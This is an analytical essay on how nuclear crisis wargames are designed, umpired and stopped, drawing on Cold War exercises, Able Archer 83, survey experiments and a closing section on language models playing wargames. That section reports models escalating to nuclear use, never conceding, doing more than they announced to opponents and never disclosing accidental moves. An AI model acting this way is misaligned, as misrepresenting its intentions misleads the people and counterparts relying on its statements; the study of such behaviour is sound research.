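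A month later, the Council's principals, who are cabinet members and other top officials, took up the scenario, and most of them favoured a nuclear reply. According to The Insider, they rejected the Kaliningrad region as a target because it was Russian territory and Moscow might strike American territory in return. They rejected the Russian troops in the invaded country because a strike there would kill too many civilians in a NATO state. They settled on Belarus, which had taken no part in the invasion.

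Kaplan is the source for the story, and the retellings differ a little. In an interview carried by the Florida broadcaster WJCT (2022), he spoke of "a couple of" Russian weapons rather than one. Tannenwald (2020), in *Reining in Nuclear War Planners*, praises the range of Kaplan's interviews and archival work, and notes that he sympathises with civilians who try to restrain the generals. The first meeting fits that sympathy, but in the second civilian leaders chose the nuclear strike, so Kaplan had little reason to slant his account of it.

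The scenario was unchanged, but the response went from conventional to nuclear. Someone who had seen only one of the records might have reported that American officials would answer a small nuclear strike in kind, or that they would not, depending on which record it was. The same problem affects every conclusion that rests on one playing of one game, including those that people draw from Proud Prophet.

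Two results are too few to show what caused the difference. The principals were more senior, but the setting also differed: the first group played a game for hours, while the second discussed it at a meeting and, in The Cipher Brief's account, decided quickly. Perhaps the principals worried more about what allies would think of a president who did not respond. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of the value of a game played once or twice is in how the players reach a decision. By that standard, the Baltic games are worth studying for the arguments about Kaliningrad and Belarus, regardless of how the players voted.

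The case also counts against a simple version of the view. The organiser of the Berlin games attributed restraint to the kind of people who reach high office, but here the most senior officials were readier to use nuclear weapons than their subordinates. They did hold back in choosing a target. They were also responding to a nuclear strike written into the scenario, so neither meeting tested whether a government would use nuclear weapons first.

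### How far to trust the restraint

Officials may hold back in a game because they know their colleagues are watching. Under Nitze's plan, each Berlin team would see everything the other had written, and a player who started a nuclear war over a road convoy would have had to face colleagues from across the government that week. But officials also care how they look in real crisis meetings, so being watched may not make the games much less realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official on Nitze's list, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was well placed to compare the two, but a game can feel like a crisis without leading to the same decisions.

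Undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Neither group faced real consequences, so the lack of consequences cannot explain the difference. The officials may have been more cautious because they had more experience, or because they had government careers to protect.

Players' concern about how others see them can also push them towards nuclear use. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defense secretary, played himself in a short exercise in which Russia fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a NATO site and the United States fired one back. His department briefed reporters on it the next day. An official who expects Moscow to read about the game has good reason to look willing to fire, whereas the Berlin players of 1961 met in secret. The department did not disclose what happened after the American strike, but former participants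 told The Cipher Brief that such games often end at that point.

Part of the restraint may come from the president rather than the players. According to Michaels, Pauly also found that players held back when they believed the president opposed nuclear use. In the CSIS games, players always got permission, and most of the games included a nuclear detonation. The comparison is loose because the CSIS players were not cabinet officials and were already fighting a major war, but it suggests that restraint depends heavily on whether someone above the players can refuse permission.

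The surviving records are also a selection. Ludvik, following Pauly, notes that censors tend to withhold data about weapons and release the players' deliberations, which should limit the bias towards uneventful games. But the released report on Proud Prophet, which did escalate, omits the course of play. Michaels grants that a believable scenario for nuclear use would need much worse circumstances than those of past crises, or some new factor, so the restraint leaders showed in those crises may not carry over. Luck may also have played a part in avoiding nuclear use. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war over Cuba at "between one in three and even".

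Even when restraint is real, it is little evidence of what happens once the threshold is crossed, since players such as those in EPSILON 72 held back partly because they doubted that limits would hold. Tannenwald reports the same doubt in actual planning in the 1970s. President Nixon and Kissinger wanted limited nuclear options for defending allies, but nobody could work out how to keep such a war limited, and they never found a scenario in which the United States would gain by firing first.

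## How umpires, scripts and stopping rules decide the outcome

When the war in a game spreads, the players may have chosen to spread it, or the organisers may have left them few other options. Robert Levine and William Jones of RAND and Thomas Schelling, then a Harvard professor, argued about this in 1964, the year the Pentagon ran SIGMA I and SIGMA II. They circulated drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games through RAND's internal mail, according to a blog post, *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the issues still mattered a generation later and republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones 1991).

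### Levine's case and Schelling's reply

Levine worried about what people take away from a game. Players who spend days inside a plausible scenario start to treat it as probable, because they have lived through that course of events and none of the others. He also objected to the ingredients. Games use "ersatz history", since their scenarios depart a long way from present events, and "ersatz people", since an American analyst playing a Soviet marshal doesn't share the marshal's character or experience. Then someone writes up the result. If readers could take the wording for a confirmed policy conclusion, Levine thought there was a substantial chance that they would. (The retellings of Proud Prophet in which every scenario ends in all-out war are a good example.)

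Schelling replied by narrowing the definition of a game to one with at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which may know the other's plans, arguments or intelligence. Players in such a game misunderstand each other, bargain, bluff and issue dares, and Schelling thought that no single analyst or cooperating team could produce those things by thinking. He compared the problem to hiding a face in a drawing. The person who drew it can't stop seeing the face, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else to judge how hard the face is to find. *Thomas Schelling: a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes a later essay in which he added that nobody, however rigorous, can list the things that would never occur to him.

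When Blue fires a single shell at a bridge, its players know that they intend to fire only one, but an enemy might not recognize that limit. Only people who don't already know Blue's intention can test whether it is visible. A Red team in another room can do this, but umpires playing Red can't, because they have read Blue's order. Many of the exercises in the record have no separate Red team, so they can't test whether an enemy would notice a limit, and they are not games by Schelling's definition.

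Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by arguing that a scenario writer could start from current newspapers and add only future equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to last until 1970, and both did. He claimed only that he could think of worse procedures, such as refighting the last war. This is a fair defence of how he chose a crisis, but it doesn't address what happens once play begins.

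Levine and Schelling could both be right. If two separate teams misunderstand each other in a game, that shows the misunderstanding is possible, which the people who wrote the war plan may not have realized. But one instance is very little evidence of how common it would be, and Levine objected to readers who assume otherwise.

### Three crises played by Jones's rules

*Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games that RAND had just played using procedures designed by Jones. The games were set in the late 1960s and covered crises on NATO's northern flank, central front and southern flank. Players could escalate as far as general war. Levine took part, as did James Schlesinger, who later became defense secretary. Averch and Lavin tried to distinguish behaviour dictated by the rules from behaviour that had a counterpart in real crises, which few other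 organisers in the record attempted.

Some of the escalation came from the players. Blue's teams argued over whether to add force in the smallest possible steps, which would test Red's intentions and give Red chances to back down, or in large jumps whose risks Red could not calculate. They began with small steps, which Red's teams mostly matched. After a few rounds, Blue concluded that more pressure at low levels was useless and moved to large jumps without testing Red's intentions further, although Red would typically have settled for minor political gains.

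The rules help to explain why Blue didn't discover this. The two sides could communicate only by formal notes or a hotline, and the control team screened both. They had no ambassadors and no informal agents whose remarks a government could disown. A note without a military move tended to look weak, so the teams sent the two together. A team that waited often lost options. Averch and Lavin judged that the lack of information contributed to the escalation. They thought a real crisis might well escalate much more slowly, but they would not say it would stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had so much prestige at stake in Europe.

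In the southern game, the umpires also kept the crisis alive. The control team played every country except the two superpowers, with full knowledge of both sides' plans. When Red learned that a key country was wavering in its loyalties, it told control that it was willing to yield to Blue's terms. Control then changed what that country did so that play could continue. Averch and Lavin defend this as legitimate, given the game's limited resources, though at a cost in realism. It probably was legitimate in a study of how people make decisions, since more play meant more decisions to study. As evidence about whether crises spread, however, the rest of that game is worth little. The players had found a way out and the umpires closed it. (Proud Prophet's control team had the same power.)

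Averch and Lavin suggest some fixes. Members of the two teams could talk directly while control listened. Alternatively, once a country's decision was going to matter, control could hand that country to a specialist or to a new player with limited information.

### Exercise Sidestep and the scenario

The organisers of a scripted exercise can decide before it begins whether nuclear weapons will be used. According to the University of Toronto's *Exercise Sidestep, 1959*, NATO held Sidestep in central Europe in early autumn 1959. In the scenario, the alliance's council saw the other side moving missiles forward, which prompted "R-Hour", the release of NATO's atomic strike force.

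The university calls Sidestep the first major NATO exercise to assume nuclear war. But the air forces had built nuclear use into the plan for Carte Blanche four years earlier, so the claim is hard to accept unless "major" means an exercise that involved the alliance's political leadership. Paul-Henri Spaak, the secretary general, said Sidestep raised questions about where to put troops, how the headquarters would function, how to integrate NATO's defences and what to do with refugees. These questions all concern how to carry on a nuclear war that has already begun.

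During the exercise, American warheads went from their usual stockpiles to battalions without any discussion of what that meant politically. Canada's delegation reported that commands more or less took the use of atomic weapons for granted, and that people increasingly found the distinction between atomic and conventional weapons unrealistic. Schelling's argument for a stable nuclear threshold depends on people continuing to see that distinction as obvious. If the Canadians were right, rehearsing with the threshold already crossed was weakening it among the officers who would have had to observe it.

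The Soviet general claimed that NATO was the first to use nuclear weapons in Sidestep. Western historians consider this an exaggeration, but the trigger for R-Hour suggests he may have had more basis for the claim than they allow. In the Toronto summary, NATO releases its strike force when it sees missiles move. A release order is not itself a strike, however, and the script may have had Soviet missiles land first.

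### A smaller strike on the menu

Even players who choose freely can choose only from the options the designer gives them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in an online survey of 2,957 American adults. Respondents read about a ground war against Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue it or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. For half of them, the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and for the other half, 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time with both strikes and the ground war as options.

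| Strike offered at first | Support for that strike | Support for either strike when both were on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

When people who had been offered only the larger strike were also offered a smaller one, support for nuclear use rose by about twelve percentage points. In that group, 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, and one of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Another 259 switched from the larger strike to the smaller one, while 23 stopped supporting a strike. Offering a larger strike to people who had been offered only the smaller one barely changed overall support for nuclear use.

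Being asked twice cannot explain the rise, because both groups answered twice. By the end, both groups had the same three options, but their support for a nuclear strike still differed by almost eight points, as the last column of the table shows. Slovic and colleagues don't stress this result. The groups differed only in which strike they had considered first. A wargame report that lists only the final options would therefore leave out part of what influenced the players, because it also matters whether a staff officer began his briefing with the strike on a capital or with the shell at the bridge.

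A single line of background had an even larger effect. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 per cent when the article did not mention American troop losses and 50 per cent when it projected 40,000 deaths.

The respondents were members of the public answering a questionnaire, with no opponent and no colleagues. The officials who played DETEX refused to use small nuclear weapons even when they were tempting, so the effect may be weaker among professionals. The survey's description of the strike also assumed containment. In nearly all versions, respondents read that the strike would hasten the end of the war and reduce further American losses to zero, so Iran could not respond in any way that killed American troops. Respondents who had to worry about retaliation might have found the smaller strike less attractive.

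Slovic and colleagues recommend that menus offering nuclear weapons always include a genuine non-nuclear option. A wargame designer who wants to study restraint, and so offers players a low-yield weapon as well as a strike on a city, may also increase the number of nuclear first uses he reports.

### Long Horn and Millennium Challenge

Exercise Long Horn was a mock war that the US Army and Air Force fought in Texas in 1952. The Aggressor troops had just seized a position deep behind the defenders' lines and were massing for another attack when a blank mortar shell burst over their heads. According to Time, the umpires announced that the blank represented an atomic artillery shell and that 1,600 men were out of action. No army had fired such a shell until the US Army did so in Nevada in May 1953.

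The umpires' figure may have been reasonable for troops crowded together in the open. But it turned a bad moment for the defenders into a success, and an officer watching could easily have concluded that one atomic shell would rescue a losing side. The heavier damage rulings of 1955 encouraged the opposite belief. No casualty table covers whether an enemy would fire an atomic shell in return.

Half a century later, in Millennium Challenge 2002, the umpires reversed a result they had already accepted. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, which mixed live troops with simulation and involved about 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red, a state in the Persian Gulf. When Blue sent him an ultimatum, he expected an attack, so he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that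 Blue could not intercept them. By the usual count, he sank sixteen American warships, including an aircraft carrier.

The control team refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. It later restricted how Red could use its air defences, including against aircraft bringing in American troops. Van Riper stopped directing Red's forces and complained that the organisers had scripted a Blue victory. Joint Forces Command later conceded in its own report that the controllers had constrained Red so much that the ending was in effect scripted.

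General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart. If Blue died on the first day, he argued, thousands of people would have nothing to do for the next two weeks, and the command would learn nothing more for its money. That was reasonable, and restarting need not have spoiled the exercise. The loss of the fleet is still a result of free play, at least within that simulation, but the umpires had removed the moves that might have prevented Blue's eventual victory, so that victory is not.

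Organisers of a game about limited nuclear use face the same temptation as those of Millennium Challenge, which featured no nuclear weapons. If Red's reply to a small strike would end the game on the first morning, an umpire with a week of play to fill has a good practical reason to rule that the reply was small, came late or missed.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held the command-post exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November 1983 to practise the change from conventional to chemical and nuclear war. In *The 1983 War Scare*, Jones (2013) published a US Air Force after-action report and a summary by SHAPE, the headquarters of NATO's supreme commander in Europe. The National Security Archive (2016) later added a fuller account of the scenario. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

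| November 1983 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4th (written in advance) | Orange attacks in every region of NATO's European command |
| 6th (written in advance) | Orange uses chemical weapons |
| 7th | The exercise begins; the supreme commander asks for political guidance on nuclear weapons |
| 8th, morning | He requests limited use against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries |
| 9th, morning | Blue carries out the limited strikes; Orange does not stop |
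| 9th, late | The supreme commander requests follow-on use |
| 10th, afternoon | The political authorities approve |
| 11th, morning | Blue carries out the follow-on strikes, and the exercise ends |

Blue's limited use of nuclear weapons looks like a clear failure. Blue fired a few to make Orange stop, but Orange kept attacking, and two days later Blue fired more. SHAPE wrote in its summary, in what reads like a finding, that Blue's use of nuclear weapons "did not stop Orange's aggression".

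But the purpose of the exercise required that outcome. If Orange had halted on the 9th, the staffs would have had no follow-on request to draft and nothing to transmit for the last two days. SHAPE lists the participants as NATO headquarters and response cells for Washington, London and NATO itself, with no Orange team. The directing staff played NATO's cell, so they supplied part of the political consent for the strikes, and presumably they also decided that Orange would not halt.

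Planners also set the scale of the nuclear exchange in Able Archer. The Air Force report mentions a decision by the supreme commander, before play began, "to reduce the level of nuclear exchange between Blue and Orange", but doesn't explain why. SHAPE says only that the scenario started at a low level of crisis, so the exercise had less nuclear play than in earlier years. If the exchange was smaller than it might have been, the reason was a planning decision, so it isn't evidence that either side in the imaginary war showed restraint.

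The National Security Archive writes in one posting that the exercise ended with almost nothing left to destroy, and in another that nothing was left. SHAPE says the exercise ended on the 11th, its final day, "in accordance with the long-planned schedule". SHAPE's explanation is more convincing, since an order to limit the nuclear exchange is hard to reconcile with a war that destroyed everything. The Air Force report adds that eight tanker aircraft in Britain took off "for survival" on the last day, which Jones reads as a likely response to a simulated Orange nuclear attack. Neither account describes what Orange hit or what would have happened on the 12th.

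The stopping rule leaves open whether the follow-on strikes would have led to a general exchange or a ceasefire. A writer who wants to argue that limited war fails can end the account at the 9th, while one who wants to argue that it holds can point out that nobody ordered a general nuclear response in five days of play.

Soviet observers did not have the exercise schedule. They could see a radio-silent airlift of about 19,000 American troops in the manoeuvres before Able Archer, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and headquarters moving to their wartime sites. Participants repeatedly referred to B-52 flights as "strikes", and the Air Force report noted concern about who might be listening. The Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence flights, suspended all other flying from 4 to 10 November and moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter. In 1990 the President's Foreign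 Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

There is still dispute over how frightened Soviet leaders were. Senior NATO participants told SHAPE's historian in 2006 that they recalled no scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the Soviet general staff, said in 1990 that he did not remember the Able Archer exercise and had felt no immediate threat of war, although he considered NATO's larger autumn manoeuvres the most dangerous. The evidence that Soviet forces reacted is much stronger than the evidence about what their leaders believed. Either way, NATO's decision to keep the simulated nuclear exchange small could have reassured only people who knew about it.

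### Why short games hide the difference

The effect of an early ending is easier to see with numbers. The ones that follow are illustrative and come from no actual game.

Suppose that after each exchange of fire, the fighting stops with probability s, continues at the same level with probability h, or rises to a higher level with probability u. These probabilities add up to 1 and stay the same throughout the war. The war counts as contained if the fighting stops before it ever rises to a higher level.

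The fighting may stop after the first exchange, which has probability s. It may continue once and then stop (h × s), or continue twice and then stop (h² × s), and so on. The chance of eventual containment is the sum of all these:

s + hs + h²s + … = s/(1 − h) = s/(s + u)

The last step works because 1 − h equals s + u. If u is 0.2 and the sides stop fairly readily, with s = 0.3 and therefore h = 0.5, the chance of containment is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If they rarely stop, with the same u but s = 0.1 and h = 0.7, the chance is 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent.

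Suppose the organisers end each game after two exchanges. The fighting may escalate after the first exchange, with probability u, or continue and then escalate after the second, with probability h × u. For the war that stops readily, the total probability of escalation is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, so 70 per cent of games have not yet escalated. For the war that rarely stops, it is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34, so 66 per cent have not. The first war is nearly twice as likely as the second to be contained, but the reported figures differ by only four percentage points.

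After a single exchange, 80 per cent of wars would stay limited in both games, because a fifth escalate at the first opportunity whatever the chance of stopping, s. A high chance of stopping helps by ending wars before later exchanges can escalate them, and a short game has few later exchanges.

| Exchanges played | Stops readily: stopped | Still fighting | Not yet escalated | Rarely stops: stopped | Still fighting | Not yet escalated |
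|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 70% | 17% | 49% | 66% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% | 61% | 28% | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 32% | 3% | 35% |
| No limit | 60% | 0% | 60% | 33% | 0% | 33% |

"Not yet escalated" includes both wars that have ended and wars that are still going. Organisers who can't run a longer game can at least report the two separately. After two exchanges, 45 per cent of the wars that stop readily are over, compared with 17 per cent of the others. Researchers would need about 40 games of each kind to tell those two figures apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). They would need more than 2,000 of each to tell 70 per cent from 66 by the same standards.

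An umpire's rulings can also change the containment rate by changing u or s. If control never lets the fighting rise, u is zero and containment is 100 per cent, even if the two sides hardly ever want to stop. If control never lets the fighting stop, as in RAND's southern game when Red offered to yield, s is zero and every war eventually escalates, however small u is. The CSIS control team approved every nuclear request and every ceasefire, which probably raised both u and s. If both rose in the same proportion, the containment rate would be unaffected, but nobody knows whether they did.

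In a real war the probabilities would change. Fear after the first nuclear explosion might make stopping more likely, as Costlow's argument implies, or wrecked communications might make it harder. Either way, the first two exchanges would be an even worse guide to later ones.

Short games are common. The Hoover Institution's *Sigma I 64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets* lists two moves for SIGMA I, although one of the record's subject tags is "3+ moves". Azure Dragon ended before China could answer a nuclear strike.

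### What a report has to disclose

A finding is something that could have come out differently if the players had chosen differently. To check whether a claim about escalation passes that test, a reader needs to know several things that after-action reports often leave out:

- Which events the organisers fixed before play, and which of those they needed for the purpose of the exercise. In Able Archer, Orange's refusal to stop belongs on this list.
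- Every option the players had, every option the rules forbade, the order in which players first saw them and what the briefing promised about their effects.
- Who played Red, the allies and the political leaders, and what those people knew of Blue's plans. The report should also give their instructions. As Schelling, in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, points out, organisers may ask players to act as a country would or as they think it ought to, and the results mean different things.
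- How the sides could communicate, how long messages took and whether control altered or blocked any of them.
- Each ruling on a use of force, with the table or judgement behind it, and each occasion on which control reversed a result, refused an offer to settle or overruled a team.
- When the organisers chose the end point, whether the players knew it, who had the last move, and how many wars had stopped, how many had escalated and how many were still going.
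- How many times the organisers ran the game and what they changed between runs.

The last item is the hardest to satisfy. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, built a RAND game around it. They wanted a record of play that analysts could study later and a design that let them change key variables and rerun the crisis. They noted that traditional political-military games did not usually have to meet either requirement.

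For many older games, the missing information can no longer be recovered. SHAPE says that few details of the incidents and messages in Able Archer survive because its archives did not keep that kind of material. The surviving material is a good source on what NATO's planners expected a war to look like, but it is weak evidence of what Orange would have done after the first strike.

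## What repeated games and language-model players add

Niblack and Kanter wanted a crisis that analysts could rerun with one variable changed. The two Baltic meetings of the Obama years differed in several ways, so a comparison can't show why one group chose a nuclear response and the other did not.

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a hotline makes Red more likely to stop after a limited strike. Proud Prophet had a hotline and Red did not stop, but the reason may have been the scenario or the people on the Red team. With forty pairs of teams, the organiser can give the hotline to twenty pairs picked at random. This will spread stubborn Red players, and any other differences between players that might matter, roughly evenly across the two groups. If Red stops in 15 of the 20 games with a hotline and in 5 of the 20 without (invented figures), the hotline is the likely cause, because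 chance alone would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

Letchford and colleagues add that, in practice, organisers must be able to repeat the game exactly, record what players do without interpreting it, and avoid hinting at what they expect to find. Even then, repetition tests only what the organisers vary. If Red can never reply to a nuclear strike, a thousand games provide no more evidence about how it would reply than one game does.

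### Confidence in a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same crisis game 115 times with 580 players, from students to senior officials and officers. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. Each team wrote a plan and chose from sixteen possible actions, then did the same for a second scenario in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

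The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. The groups differed only in whether teams had a cyber weapon against the network the neighbour's leaders would use to order a nuclear launch, and whether the teams' own network had the same weakness.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
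| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams with a vulnerable command network did not fire early here, although many writers had predicted that a country in that position would do so for fear of losing the ability to fire at all. In the group with the vulnerability but no cyber weapon, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyber attack on its command network.

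If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages in the last column represent roughly six teams and three teams. The contrast between teams with the cyber weapon and teams without it would then be hard to explain by chance, but the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Schneider and her co-authors attribute the result to overconfidence, since the two cards handed to players described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical terms. One card, though, described the team's weapon as having a high probability of success, while the other cited intelligence reports that the enemy assessed its own weapon that way, which leaves more room for doubt. But about 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan, even though they had been given no card with an assurance that it would work.

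No team faced an opponent, and no umpire ruled on its plan. A team that fired nuclear weapons after a cyber attack never learned whether the attack had stopped the enemy from firing back, as the team's card said it would for an uncertain time. The experiment therefore shows what leads teams to plan a first strike, but not whether the war would then have stayed limited.

It does add to the evidence that players hold back. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for pushing to use them. Players used nuclear weapons more in the CSIS games, but the control team there always gave them permission.

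Less reassuringly, the weakness led some teams to give launch authority to junior commanders or plan to automate launches, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack on the country or a cyberattack on the command network. Such a rule removes the restraint that the same players showed when they had to decide for themselves.

### SIGNAL

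Players do face opponents in SIGNAL, a game that Letchford and colleagues built at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley. Three players run the invented countries of Orange, Green and Purple, two of which have nuclear weapons. In each of five rounds, the players negotiate, put tokens on the map where they might act, and pay to lay cards face down. The back of a card shows whether the action is nuclear, but not which nuclear weapon it is. The players then take turns carrying out their actions, and fixed rules determine the results. The first campaign, which ended in December 2019, produced 447 usable online games and 32 on a board.

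The design varied one factor, the arsenal. Some nuclear-armed players had only large weapons, which destroy several areas of the map for the rest of the game. Others also had a precise low-yield weapon that destroys one area, and a weapon whose electromagnetic pulse disables infrastructure for a round. The design can test the claim that smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely. The Heritage and CSIS researchers argued about that claim with far less control over what varied.

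Letchford and colleagues mainly describe the design and how play was distributed. Players placed 39 per cent of their tokens on small neutral states that made up about 17 per cent of the map, so much of the competition was over places they could lose without losing home territory. The three countries won about equally often online. In the board version, Orange won considerably more often despite having no nuclear weapons, although there were few board games.

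Perhaps the most useful result is that, in early tests, even a superficial resemblance to real countries changed how people played. The designers therefore made the map as unfamiliar as they could. This made the comparison between arsenals cleaner, but it also removed an influence on players' choices that would presumably also affect leaders in Washington or Beijing.

A nuclear attack in the game costs about as much as other attacks, and the player with the highest score after the fifth round wins. The designers left out any automatic penalty for nuclear use because they wanted players to establish their own norms and punishments. But a player who launches a nuclear attack near the end of the fifth round leaves the victim little or no chance to punish it. Both groups of players play under these rules, so the difference between them is more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use,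 which the designers could change by setting a different price for a nuclear attack.

### Payne's tournament

Researchers have since replaced the human players with language models, which can repeat a game far more cheaply. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in wargames among invented nations, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China game, and that the models' answers changed with the scenario.

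Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Unlike in the Heritage simulations, each side had its own model, which had no access to the other's reasoning. One country, Alpha, had more nuclear weapons, and the other, Beta, had the larger army.

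On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's. The ladder had eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional steps, and ten steps from nuclear signalling to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the options but not their numerical values.

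Any action at the level of nuclear signalling or above carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. At a 10 per cent risk, a side that takes ten such actions has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

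| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, which escalated moves at random. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and several tactical strikes in the other. It had described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the rule turned them into an attack on cities.

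No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Most opponents did not step down after a nuclear move. Payne reports that they did so 25 per cent of the time after any nuclear-level move and 18 per cent of the time after tactical use or worse, though an appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28) for what seems to be the same thing.

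The announcements did not reliably indicate how limited the actions would be. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of the ladder, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. Although the instructions prompted the models to consider disclosing their accidents, none ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate escalation. This agrees with the view that the other side will not recognise a limit, though these models had some reason to distrust each other.

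### What Payne's scoring rewarded

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in. The rules offer a more ordinary explanation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game outright. The game could also end with a surrender, with both sides choosing strategic nuclear war on the same turn, or at the turn limit. The two sides had no way to end it by agreeing to a ceasefire, so a model that proposed one could gain nothing by it. (The scoring doesn't explain everything, because a symbolic concession would have cost hardly more than the return to the starting positions that models chose 45 times.)

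The scoring also favoured nuclear weapons. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a single tactical nuclear strike scored 450, so crossing the nuclear threshold could move the front much further than any conventional offensive. Another rule limited the value of threats against cities until one side had used a tactical weapon. Payne meant this to preserve the threshold, but it gave a side that wanted to gain from such threats a reason to cross it. The models received the outcome of every turn but not the formula.

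An attack on cities meant mutual defeat only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Otherwise, the attacker could gain enough territory to win before the victim replied. The most hopeful result is that at least 17 of the 20 games with tactical nuclear use never reached strategic war. But most games ended when one side took a decisive lead, so that count includes wars that the scoring rule cut short, as with the short games in the worked example.

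The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that success "requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. This was the scenario in which Gemini chose strategic war. In another, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that all options must be considered. The briefing on Beta's leader described him as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

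All three models played under these rules, so the rules can't explain why they behaved differently. Payne also had each model play both countries, and each kept its habits when it changed sides. The tournament is therefore decent evidence that the models differed, but each model appeared only 14 times, so the exact percentages could easily change in another run.

### Deadlines

Payne most stresses the difference between games with and without a deadline. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop by turn 40. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of those games, it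 reasoned on the last turn that it was behind and would have no other chance to recover.

Payne changed the scenario along with the deadline, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines included the one that called for decisive nuclear action and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne mentions earlier runs of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Those runs are the right comparison, but he gives no figures for them.

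A fixed last turn gives any losing player a reason to gamble, but real governments rarely face a known date after which nothing more can happen. In Payne's resource scenario, mining permits expire on turn 15 and the side that is ahead takes everything. A real government that fired a nuclear weapon to win those permits would still have to deal with the country it attacked.

### The same question many times

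Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested language models without an opponent or a score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

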